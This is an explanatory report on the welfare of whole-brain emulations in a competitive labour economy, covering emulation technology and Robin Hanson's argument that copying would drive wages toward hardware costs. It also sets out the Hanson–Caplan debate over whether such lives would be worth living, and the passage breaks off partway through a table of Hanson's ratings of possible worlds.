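# The Welfare of Brain Emulations in a Competitive Labor Economy

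## What an emulation is, and the assumptions behind an emulation economy

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Some writers call it an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book on how emulations would earn a living, calls it an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If someone did, anyone with the hardware could copy an emulated worker as many times as there were jobs to fill, and competition among the copies might then hold their pay close to the cost of the computers that run them. Because no such economy exists to observe, all sides of the debate over whether it would be good for emulations rely on economic theory, philosophical argument and analogy with human life, plus some neuroscience on whether the technology is possible.

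### Making one

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, likened brain emulation to "porting" a program to a new machine. A programmer can port software without understanding what it does, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Likewise, engineers would not need a theory of memory or reasoning, but they would need a model of each small part of the brain (a synapse, a cell, or perhaps a cluster of cells) good enough to predict how the part's state changes as its neighbors act on it. They would then take a brain apart, record every part with its state and connections, and run the combined model on a computer. If the models of the parts are right, the emulation responds to a given input as the original person would have.

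*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in emulating a brain: recording, mapping and modeling. Researchers first record activity in a living brain to learn how its neurons fire. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, photograph each slice under an electron microscope and trace every neuron through the slices to produce a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. Finally, they build a computer model from the connectome, tune it against the recordings and give it a simulated or robotic body. Mapping destroys the brain, so the first people to be emulated would leave no living original.

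### What people could do with an emulation

Once a mind exists as data, people can perform most of the same operations on it as on other data, and a few of these account for nearly all the economic consequences.

The most basic operation on an emulation is saving it. If the hardware lets someone read out the complete state of the emulated brain, they can store it as a snapshot and start any number of copies from it. A copy starts with the memories, skills and habits the emulation had when it was saved, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one scanned person make up a clan. The most important point for an employer is that copies need no childhood or schooling, so it can train one contract lawyer and make ten thousand copies.

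Pausing an emulation means stopping the computer and keeping the saved state. This requires only storage, and the emulation would presumably notice nothing except that the clock had jumped.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimated that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, probably across a range from a millionth of human speed to a million times it. If running at *s* times human speed costs *c* × *s* per calendar hour, then an hour of the emulation's own experience, its subjective time, takes 1/*s* calendar hours and costs *c* at any speed. A retired emulation can run at a thousandth of human speed for a thousandth of what human speed would cost per calendar year, and Hanson expects many to retire this way.

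Deleting a running emulation erases its state. If an earlier snapshot survives, only what has changed since then is lost. That might be very little, because Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes. Whether such an erasure counts as a death is one of the main disputes, and it becomes pressing once employers make copies for a single short task.

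### Hanson's scenario

The 1994 version assumes that computers reach the power of a human brain, and neuroscientists learn to model its small parts, before anyone works out how to write an equally capable artificial intelligence from scratch. Investors then have good reason to pay for the first emulations, which can begin earning in trades that need little contact with the physical world (Hanson's examples include mathematics and novel-writing). An emulation who thinks a copy would find life worth living at the going wage may agree to make one, and may keep agreeing until wages fall to the least she would accept. Only a few emulations need to reason this way for this to happen. The population grows as fast as factories can build hardware and the economy can absorb new workers, so total wealth rises while wages fall. Before long, most emulations descend from the few people who were most willing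 to work for little and who valued life even when it was hard.

*The Age of Em* describes a society in which emulations crowd into a few hot, dense cities and spend their time, at work and at leisure, mostly in virtual reality. They work most of the time, perhaps twelve subjective hours a day, and most of them are temporary copies. A thousand highly productive clans earn most of the wages. Ordinary humans, displaced from most jobs, live comfortably at the margins. Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical, so an emulation would live through nearly three subjective years in a single day. The economy doubles every few weeks, but to an emulation at that speed one doubling would take about as long as a human career. He guesses that the whole era might last a year or two of calendar time, which a typical emulation would experience as a thousand years or more.

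Hanson assumed cheap emulations and then applied standard results from physics, economics and the social sciences. Where he had to pick a number, he took the most likely value or the one that made further analysis simplest. His detailed scenario is therefore best read as a worked example, in which the main mechanisms could hold even if most of the details turn out wrong.

### What the scenario takes for granted

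The scenario depends mainly on four assumptions: that faithful emulation is possible, that it is cheap, that human-like minds are still worth hiring when it arrives, and that emulations are conscious.

Hanson argued from physics that faithful emulation is possible. Ordinary physical and chemical processes are finite and local, and brain states survive small disturbances, so a good enough model of each part of the brain ought to exist, even if it is hard to find. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that quantum gravity effects play an important role in the brain, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely. A more practical worry is that no one knows how much biology a faithful model must include. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, hormones, neuropeptides and the rules by which synapses change among the candidates, and treat the question as one for experiments to settle. The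 question also matters for welfare, because Hanson expected that models with a detail wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide, and developers might run many of these before getting one right.

The assumption that emulations are cheap is two assumptions, one about scanning and one about hardware. Developers pay for a scan once per person, but hardware costs continue for as long as each copy runs. Expensive hardware would stop the transition to an emulation economy, while expensive scanning would only slow it, since copies of a few scanned people could still fill a labor market.

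The third assumption is open to challenge because artificial intelligence of some other design might do the same work for less. In 1994 Hanson assumed that such AI is very hard to build. In 2016 he projected that AI research would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived.

He also assumed that markets would be competitive and lightly regulated, and that engineers would understand brains too poorly to make more than a few useful changes to them. As discussed later, the first assumption may not hold if proposals for legal protection are adopted, and the second may not hold if engineers learn to edit minds for work.

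Unlike the other assumptions, the assumption that emulations are conscious is not needed for the economics. An emulation that did a good lawyer's work but felt nothing would earn the same wage and push down salaries just as much. But it would have no welfare, so the rest of this report assumes for the sake of argument that emulations are conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind, just as a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch hold that consciousness depends on a machine's physical causal structure, and that a conventional digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it fully simulated a human brain.

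### How far off it is

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

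The fruit fly is the current test case. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes the maps of the adult fly's central nervous system as "effectively complete at scale". In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems published a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company plans to do the same within two years for a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

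*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, distinguishes what Eon's engineers had measured from what they had filled in. The underlying brain model, which a Berkeley group published in 2024, takes from the map only the wiring and the number of contacts between each pair of neurons. Another program guessed each synapse's chemical transmitter from the images. Every neuron has the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Even with these simplifications, switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons sends activity, within a few steps, to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. When the Berkeley group checked the model's predictions in living flies, some held and some failed.

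Enthusiasts later produced demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations he examined never ran the full loop from sensation to movement.

Convincing behavior is weak evidence that an emulation works the way the original brain does. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached the connectome of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. The worm's wiring has nothing to do with how flies walk, so the resemblance must have come from the training. This matters more for a human emulation than for a fly, because an employer might be satisfied with the right behavior, while anyone asking whether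 the worker is suffering wants to know what produces it.

None of this is close to possible for a whole human brain. The largest piece mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole. The original data release identified about 16,000 cells in it, of which human reviewers had fully checked 104. Based on figures collected by Zanichelli and colleagues, mapping an entire brain by electron microscopy within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes running in parallel, and at fine resolution the images would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

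Those are problems of scale, which money and automation do reduce. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse connectome, whereas Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a way to produce the full map for about $100 million. Recording brain activity looks much harder, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge that recording every neuron in a working human brain will never be possible. Modelers would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

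Hanson's economy depends on an hour of emulation costing less than a person's hourly wage. Researchers at Fudan University have simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. They had to extrapolate the wiring from coarse brain scans, and the model still ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Each simulated hour therefore took roughly a million processor-hours or more.

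Published forecasts put a human emulation decades away. The Asimov Press essay expects one within "the next few decades", but not within the next few years. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, sets a twenty-year horizon for a functional "digital twin" of the human brain. Both argue for funding the work, so their forecasts may be too optimistic. The term "digital twin" also covers much less ambitious projects. The one Stanford University announced in November 2026 will be an AI model trained on scans of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), which makes it a simulation by the definition above.

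### What would make an emulation's life go well

Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare, meaning what makes a life good for the one who lives it, into three families.

Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count toward welfare. They would judge the emulation's welfare by how good or bad it feels from one subjective hour to the next. They would care about its wages or deletion only so far as these changed how much pleasant or unpleasant experience it has.

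On the second account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. A desire theorist would ask whether the emulation's desires are satisfied, including its desires about being copied, paused and erased, and might also ask how it came to have them.

The third account is a list of things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, typically friendship, knowledge, achievement and some control over one's own life. Someone who accepts this account would check how much of the list is still possible in a life of near-constant work.

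On all three accounts, a life is worth living if it contains more good than bad for whoever lives it, but the accounts can differ on which lives meet that standard. An emulation might work twelve subjective hours a day, enjoy nearly all of them, want nothing else and know nobody outside her team. A hedonist and a desire theorist would both say that she is doing very well. An objective list theorist might think that she has lost most of what matters and cannot recognize the loss.

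## Why copying would push wages down to the cost of hardware

How much an emulation has to work depends on how much she earns per hour of work and how much it costs to run her for an hour. Hanson argues from ordinary supply and demand alone that copying would make these two amounts nearly equal.

### The contract lawyer

In Hanson's 1994 example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The lawyer has no feelings about having more people like herself around. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's pay would cover some minimum standard of living.

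If the going wage is well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware instead of needing it as a gift, and repay the loan out of its earnings, though the debt could become a form of bondage. The lender makes a profit, and the copy may still think its life worth having.

Hanson then adds the lawyer's feelings about copies. She may enjoy their company but dislike competing with them for work. All these considerations together determine the lowest expected income at which she would agree to one more copy. Suppose, for illustration, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and her minimum is $2,000. A copy is worth making at $100,000, and still is at $50,000, after earlier copies have pushed fees down. She can go on copying until a contract lawyer earns about $2,000.

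Many emulated lawyers might refuse to make copies on these terms, but a single willing lawyer can supply any number of workers. Unless the willing lawyers are few enough to collude to keep wages up, pay for the whole trade drops to about the lowest wage any capable emulation will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those now working are copies of one woman.

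The same thing can happen in a trade that no emulation has yet learned. If the wage there exceeds an emulation's minimum by enough to cover her training, someone can profitably lend her the money for it. The relevant wage is pay per unit of work, so an emulation who wants twice as much per hour as another but drafts three times as many contracts is cheaper to hire.

### What the wage would pay for

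In an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the wage for each type of job as a sum of three costs:

wage = hardware + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium

The cost of hardware is the cost of renting and running enough computing power for one emulated brain. The premium is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for a given type of job.

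Suppose, again with invented figures, that hardware costs $1,000 a year. Training one emulation as a contract lawyer costs $10 million, and 100,000 copies of her each work for one year, so each copy has to bring in $100 toward the training. If the premium is $50, the wage comes to $1,150 a year. Changing only the number of copies gives very different wages:

| Trained copies | Training cost per copy | Yearly wage |
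|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $11,050 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $1,150 |
| 10,000,000 | $1 | $1,051 |

Specialists in small trades therefore earn more, but most of the difference goes to whoever paid for their training. Out of $1,150, the owner of the hardware gets $1,000, the investor in training gets $100, and the emulation keeps at most $50, enough to buy about 18 more days of running time.

Hanson's estimate in *The Age of Em* is less exact. He expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time developers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In the example, that allows a wage of up to $4,000, which would leave the emulation with $2,900 after hardware and training. She could then spend most of her existence at leisure, which she could not do with only $50 left over. The theory gives much better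 grounds for predicting a large fall in wages than for predicting exactly where they would settle.

### The two floors

Hanson distinguishes two limits that could stop wages from falling further. Wages reach a values limit when almost no capable emulation thinks it is worth making a copy at the current wage. They reach a subsistence limit when a lower standard of living would reduce an emulation's output so much that she could no longer afford even that lower standard. For example, taking away an hour of rest might save 4% of her hardware costs but leave her so tired that she did 10% less work. Nobody would gain from that cut, so competition would not force it on her.

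Few people today who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay, so if values stayed the same, wages would stop falling at the values limit. Hanson expects values to change, because the emulations most willing to work for little would make the most copies. This matters for welfare because wages stop falling at the values limit when emulations judge that a poorer life would not be worth starting, whereas at the subsistence limit they stop only because poorer workers would be less productive.

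Even at the subsistence limit, Hanson does not expect emulations to become as poor as possible. A clan that made copies only because it liked having them would grow for a while, then lose ground to clans that invested in skills or useful rest. In the long run, competition removes spending that does not pay for itself. An emulated lawyer could still spend an evening with friends if that improved the next morning's work.

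"Subsistence" also means something different for an emulation. A human on subsistence pay is often hungry or sick, but an emulation need never feel hunger, disease or physical pain, and Hanson told Gizmodo that spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain that enjoys them. She would instead be short of time, because her computer costs as much to run while she rests as while she works. If she works eight hours and rests for sixteen, she uses three hours of hardware for each hour of work. She would also have almost no savings, which would make it hard to leave a bad job or survive a gap between jobs. If she cannot pay, the owner of the hardware can pause her, slow her down or erase her.

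Hanson tries to reassure readers by pointing out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, asked whether a middle-class American parent would feel any better if she heard this about her own child. Caplan is right that a way of life can be common without being good. But the hardship of those lives is also weak evidence that emulations would suffer at subsistence, since much of it came from hunger and disease, which emulations need not experience.

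### Malthus and the guaranteed income

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall to near subsistence. Over the last two centuries, the world economy has grown faster than the human population, and average incomes have risen. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives two reasons why population has not caught up. Many people want fewer children than they could support, and human reproduction is slow. A couple can have at most about one child a year, and each child takes about 15 years to reach reproductive age.

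Copying removes the biological delay, and Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double in days or less. Even if most emulations don't want many copies, a minority who do can keep the population growing, since their copies will mostly want the same thing. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and no economy could keep up with that rate of copying.

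Bostrom concludes that a program that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt. Suppose the guarantee is $1,000 a year, there are a million emulations, and the government can spend $1 trillion a year on the program. At first it costs $1 billion, a thousandth of the budget. If the population doubles every week, the program uses up the budget in ten weeks. If the budget doubled every four weeks, which is faster than any economy has ever grown, the money would last about three weeks longer. Settling other planets would not solve the problem either. Even if people spread outward at the speed of light, Bostrom notes, their resources would grow only as a power of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

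In practice factories would run out of chips before the population had doubled many times, and the guarantee would push up the price of the chips that remained. But the basic problem is that the program pays people to make copies, since each new copy brings its own income. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, mentions that this could be avoided if offspring received their resources from their parents instead of from a common pool. An emulation who wanted ten copies would have to divide what she owned among them, and her decision would not affect anyone else's income.

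The same distinction between wages and property explains how ordinary humans could do well in this economy. Caplan, at Econlib (2011), summarized the position he and Hanson had reached as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon was an economist who argued that growing populations make people richer. Wages fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but humans also own land, companies and hardware, while most copies own only their ability to work.

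### What could keep wages higher

In a passage reprinted at Econlib, *The Age of Em* bases its wage forecast on the assumptions that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. The lawyer's case supports the first assumption, since a few willing people would be enough. The second is less certain, and wages could also stay up if talent, training or hardware is scarce.

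Talented lawyers earn more than janitors today partly because there are few of them. Once a talented lawyer is an emulation, employers can have as many copies of her as they want. Hanson therefore expects most of the extra pay for being smart, healthy or good-looking to disappear, and employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. But the extra pay disappears only if at least two clans have the talent. If the best clan drafts 30% more contracts per hour than the next best, it can charge almost 30% more before clients switch. On a wage of $1,150 a year, that is up to $345 per copy, nearly seven times the premium in the example. The members would benefit if the clan spent this money on them, but it might spend it on training or more copies instead.

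A clan could also limit its own numbers. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies would decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no member could undercut the rest. Such coordination might be fairly easy among people who share a past and a personality. An agreement between several clans would be harder to maintain, because each would gain by breaking it.

Human workers sometimes hold wages up without a formal union. Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Social Norms as a Determinant of Aggregate Labor Supply*, ran an experiment with employers in 183 local labor markets in rural India. Although unemployment was high, only 1.8% of agricultural workers would take a job below the prevailing wage when other workers could see their choice, compared with 26% when they could not. The social norm against undercutting therefore depended on workers seeing each other's choices.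 A laborer who undercuts the others takes only one job, but a clan of emulations that does so can fill every job in the trade, so clans would have to detect secret copying almost perfectly to hold wages up.

The owner of a training program could also hold wages up. Hanson compares trained emulations to software, which companies sell for much more than the cost of one more copy in order to recover their development costs. The formula already includes that recovery. A company that owned the only trained contract lawyer could charge more, up to the price at which a rival would find it worthwhile to train another. If the rival expected to sell only 50,000 copies, it would need $200 from each, so the first company could charge nearly $200 instead of $100. Employers would pay more and the company would profit, but the lawyer would still have $50.

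A shortage of hardware would have a similar effect on a much larger scale. Suppose one emulation's legal work is worth $100,000 a year and there is hardware for only 10,000 emulations. Any number of copies would be willing to run on it, so they would bid the rent up to nearly $100,000 a year per emulation. Wages would be high, but almost all of the money would go to the owners of the computers. Human lawyers would do well while the shortage lasted, because they would not have to pay this rent.

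### The mechanism in growth models

Hanson built a formal version of the argument in the late 1990s in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It adapts a standard growth model in which output depends on technology, labor, computers and other capital. Labor is the sum of human workers and machines that can replace them, whether emulations or another kind of AI.

While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers until each one earns exactly what the same computer would earn in any other use. From then on, for humans and machines alike,

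wage = *P* × (*I* + *d*)

where *P* is the price of a computer, *I* is the interest rate and *d* is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. The owner needs *I* to match the return on other investments, and *d* to make up for the computer's loss of value. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *d* about 0.35. With interest at 5%, a computer that costs $2,500 and can run one worker has to earn about $1,000 a year, the hardware cost in the earlier example.

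With what Hanson calls conservative values for the other inputs, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before machine workers arrive and 45% a year afterward, so it doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages halve every two years, along with computer prices. If the machine workers are emulations, their pay would still buy about the same amount of running time, because most of their cost of living is computing. Humans who live on wages have no such protection, because cheaper chips do not make food and housing cheaper to the same degree. Humans who own a constant share of the capital get richer quickly.

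Hanson's model leaves out hardware shortages because it assumes that factories can produce any amount of capital instantly. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) instead treats computing power as limited at any one time but growing without bound. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power. In the long run, people's wages then depend on what it would cost to replace their work with computing. Wages converge to exactly that cost for people whose most computing-intensive work AI also does, and settle somewhat below it for people in work that society leaves to humans. Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, concludes that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed, although labor's share of total income would shrink toward zero.

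The mechanism here is the same as in Hanson's forecast, but the outcome looks opposite because the worker is human. Restrepo's humans are paid the price of the computing they save, and they keep the money because their own brains run on food. An emulation in the same job would earn the same wage but would have to rent the computing she runs on. If she needed as much computing as the system that set the wage, her rent would equal her whole wage. Restrepo does not discuss emulations' living standards, but this follows from his wage rule.

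How high the wage would be depends on what else is scarce. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), says average wages are higher if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) covers a case in which production also needs ordinary capital, such as factories. There, when AI can replace labor perfectly, adding more AI lowers both wages and what each unit of AI earns for its owner. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages under full automation could rise or fall, depending partly on natural resources and the direction of technical change. Which of these cases is right matters a great deal to a human but less to an emulation, because her wage and her rent tend to move together.

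### If other AI can do the job for less

Now suppose an AI system that is not an emulation can do the contract lawyer's job equally well for $500 a year. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses the rule that where AI can replace a worker, the effective price of the work is the lower of the worker's wage and the price of the AI. Clients will therefore pay no more than $500. The emulation's hardware alone costs $1,000, so she would lose $500 a year even if she gave up her premium and the investor wrote off her training. As a result, no employer would hire her and no investor would pay for copies.

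Cheaper chips would not help her if computing made up most of the cost of both systems. Halving the price of chips would cut her hardware cost to $500 and the AI's cost to $250. She would need a much more efficient way of running the emulation.

Some economists argue from the principle of comparative advantage that workers can always find employment by specializing in whatever they are least bad at, even if machines are better at everything. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* accepts the principle but points out that it puts no lower limit on wages. A human with savings might take a job at $500 a year, because her savings keep her alive whether or not she works. But running an emulation for that job would use $1,000 of computing to do $500 of work, when the same computing could run two of the AI systems.

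If AI could do every job for less than the cost of an emulation's hardware, the emulation economy would not arise. Some emulations might still live on savings or other people's generosity, but there would be no vast population working for subsistence pay. If AI were cheaper only in some jobs, emulations could fill the others, and the wage formula would still apply to those jobs.

Hanson believed such AI was far off partly because of an informal survey. He told Gizmodo that veteran AI researchers typically said their own subfields had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, which implied another two to four centuries of work. He made that forecast before language models could draft contracts and write software, and it now looks far too long. Since a human emulation still appears to be decades away, cheaper AI is probably the most serious challenge to the scenario.

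If emulations came before cheap AI, billions of copies might already exist when AI pushed their wages below the cost of running them. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the era of emulations would end once AI could match them at competitive hardware costs. Copies without savings would then depend on someone else to pay for their hardware.

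## The view that most emulations would have lives worth living

An emulation's wage determines how much running time she can buy, but not whether her life is good for her. Hanson thinks most emulations would have lives that are good for them. On the website for *The Age of Em*, he writes, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em."

Hanson is reluctant to say much more than that. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asks his critics to judge his forecasts by their accuracy and scope, not by how much they like the scenario. He told Andy Fitch in an interview, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he was not recommending the emulation world. Caplan doubts this neutrality. He complains in an Econlib post that Hanson regularly paints the era in a favorable light, but when someone finds his reassurances unconvincing, says he is only describing it, then returns to advocacy a few days later.

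Caplan has a point, because Hanson's writing contains a case in favor of the emulation era. Emulations would be poor, but they would avoid most of the things that make poverty bad. Nearly everyone who ever lived was poor, and few people would say that all those lives were worthless. Most emulations would also exist because someone with the same memories and values had agreed to their creation.

### Poor but comfortable

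In a passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib (2016), Hanson compares emulations with the poor of earlier centuries and with a billion people alive today. Anyone who thinks that life at subsistence cannot be worth living has to say the same about the lives of those billion people and of most of her own ancestors. A medieval farmer might have gone hungry every spring and buried several children, but most people would hesitate to say that it would have been better if he had never been born.

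The comparison with medieval farmers is a good reply to someone who assumes that life at subsistence can't be worth living, but it is much weaker as evidence that emulations would live well. A population stays at subsistence when births and deaths balance, and they can balance at quite different standards of living. A village where couples have few children can eat fairly well, while one where they have many may stop growing only when hunger and disease kill enough of them. No one measured whether medieval farmers' lives contained more good than bad, so the argument relies on our reluctance to say that they didn't. Surveys of poor people today are more direct evidence. When Caplan objected that no parent would find the comparison comforting, Hanson replied that he had called it "worth remembering", which is different from telling readers not to worry.

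More importantly, he claims that emulations would be poor in a different way. He expects them to be free of hunger and sickness, and to have excellent entertainment, work that is at least modestly challenging, and a comfortable retirement of indefinite length. They would also feel less shame about being poor, because nearly everyone they knew would be poor too.

The last two of these fit badly with the rest of his scenario. Hanson expects faster emulations to have higher status, and he told Fitch that an emulation would resent slowing down and see it as a failure, but retirement usually means slowing down. Even if the era lasted two calendar years, the upper end of Hanson's guess, a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience less than 18 hours of it, so her retirement could be indefinite only if whoever came next kept her running.

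Readers raised a different doubt about comfort in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book. One thought that luxurious surroundings could give only so much pleasure, and that emulations who cared about them would lose out to others who thought only about work. A reply, apparently from Hanson, was that surroundings could be luxurious without being too distracting. That seems right, since competition is unlikely to remove something that costs almost nothing. But an emulation who works twelve hours a day has little waking time to enjoy a beautiful apartment, so whether her life is pleasant will depend much more on how the work feels.

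Caplan also asks why employers would let emulations stay comfortable. Emulations need not feel hunger or pain, but whoever controls the software could cause either, and could threaten to do so unless they worked harder. Hanson answers that, judging by the research on motivating workers, threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical jobs. He thinks the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and fear of pain doesn't motivate them.

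Caplan replied that this research is about workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while working in fear of execution. He also argues that slave owners often offered rewards as well as threats because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who relied on threats alone would set some quotas too high, and would then punish people who had done their best. An owner of ten thousand copies of one lawyer would know very accurately how much she can do, so he could rely on threats much more.

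One weapons program is weak evidence that terror makes people better at complex work. But Hanson's picture of comfortable poverty depends on emulations being able to leave, and he does not promise that they could. He says only that there is no good reason to expect most of them to be slaves, partly because low wages leave little profit in owning one. In the earlier example, an owner who stopped paying the contract lawyer would save the $50 premium in her wages. If Caplan is right about fear, the owner would also gain any extra work she did out of fear.

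### What agreeing to a copy shows

Suppose that emulations can refuse to be copied. An emulated contract lawyer who agrees to a copy is then judging what its life will be like, and she knows far more about that than parents know about the life of a child they decide to have. The copy will begin with her memories, tastes and values. She can also look at copies who already do the job, and Hanson expects emulations to learn a good deal about their own futures by watching older copies in the same line of work.

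Her agreement is also better evidence than the fact that she goes on living. Unhappy people often stay alive because they fear dying or because someone depends on them, but neither is a reason to start another life like one's own.

If an emulation doesn't care about her copies, her consent to being copied is weak evidence that their lives will be worth living. As one participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion pointed out, an egoist who doesn't identify with her copies has nothing to lose, so she might agree without any assurances about what happens to them. Her consent would be much stronger evidence if she thought she might wake up as one of the copies. If she makes 1,000 of them, then 1,000 of the 1,001 emulations who remember agreeing will have the new job.

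Even if she cares about the copy as much as herself, she may choose a life that doesn't make her happy. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, Hanson himself lists choices that people expect to make even though they expect to be less happy, such as picking money over sleep, friends, leisure or a shorter commute. These sound very much like the choices of someone an employer would want to copy. A desire theorist could still say that the copy's life goes well, since she gets what she wants. But a hedonist could not conclude much from her consent, because an emulation who feels bored and anxious for eleven hours and content for one might sincerely say that she is glad to exist.

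If selection for copying favors people who value life "even when life is hard or short", as Hanson predicted, then the fact that they value their lives is much weaker evidence that those lives are good. Suppose that 90% of ordinary people would agree to be copied if the copy's life would be good, and 30% would agree if it would be bad. Someone's agreement then triples the odds that the copy's life is good. After many rounds of copying, the population consists mostly of people who agree to nearly anything, and the figures might be 99% and 95%. Agreement would then raise the odds by only about 4%.

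Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose a job is slightly bad for everyone who does it, giving them a welfare of −10 on a scale where zero is neutral. A thousand candidates each estimate how good the life would be, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. About 160 of them will estimate it above zero and agree to be copied, and the employer needs only one. Warnings from copies who had done the job would correct some of these mistakes, but a clan that ignored the warnings could still fill every vacancy.

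In the *Superintelligence 18* thread, the commenter who appears to be Hanson answered this sort of worry by saying that if a large share of people would accept copies at low wages, employers would not need to select very hard to find willing ones. If true, this would strongly support the view, because indifference or error could hardly explain the consent of half the population. But the wage argument works even if almost everyone refuses, and Hanson told Fitch that a few hundred types of people might supply most of the world's labor. We therefore could not infer from the existence of such an economy whether ordinary people would have agreed to live in it.

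Better evidence would come from emulations who had lived this life for years and could leave it. Hanson expects that they would usually have a right to suicide. If experienced workers could also quit or retire, rarely did, and said they would agree again, their consent would be harder to dismiss. Short jobs would not provide even this evidence. A copy who despaired after a day might leave no record of it, and her employer could start another from a snapshot taken that morning.

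### Looking at the era through its residents' eyes

In a post that *Superintelligence 18* quotes at length, Hanson compares people who reject this future to parents who disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or taking a job with a cigarette company. They may be right to, he says, but they should first look closely at how the child lives and ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking was really one of their core values. Foragers disapproved of farmers, and farmers of industrial life, and we would advise both to learn more about their descendants before disowning them. Hanson therefore asks his readers to find out what emulations would enjoy, what they would be proud of and what they would dislike about us. If a reader is still appalled after doing this, he says he can't be confident that she is wrong.

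This is sensible advice, and a closer look does sometimes change a first impression. For example, Hanson told Fitch that the residents of a city full of copies of a few hundred people, which sounds depressingly uniform, would pay attention to smaller differences and feel as distinct from each other as we do.

But he also told Fitch that nearly everyone prefers the culture of their own time because they grew up in it. If so, we should discount both our distaste for emulations' lives and their approval of them. The earliest emulations could probably judge best, since they would remember being human adults and could compare the two lives. Later ones might remember only a human childhood, or no human life at all.

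### How much biological humans count

When Hanson showed Caplan an early draft, Caplan's main concern was that Hanson had written too little about ordinary humans. On Econlib, Caplan estimates that they take up about 2% of the book, and says that an author who was really neutral about whether emulations are conscious would have given them half. Hanson explained that very little happens to biological humans during the era. Caplan found this bizarre, since in Hanson's scenario they become enormously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be and how many children they would have.

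To find out what Hanson valued, Caplan asked him at Econlib (2016) to rate three worlds from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson objected that his personal values had no bearing on the quality of the book, but he answered after redefining 0 and 10 as the worst and best cases for the whole future.

| World Caplan asked about | How Hanson interpreted it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as it is now | Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
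| The age of emulations | Civilization gets this far and has a decent chance of continuing | 5 |
| The same, with human extinction within a year | Biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

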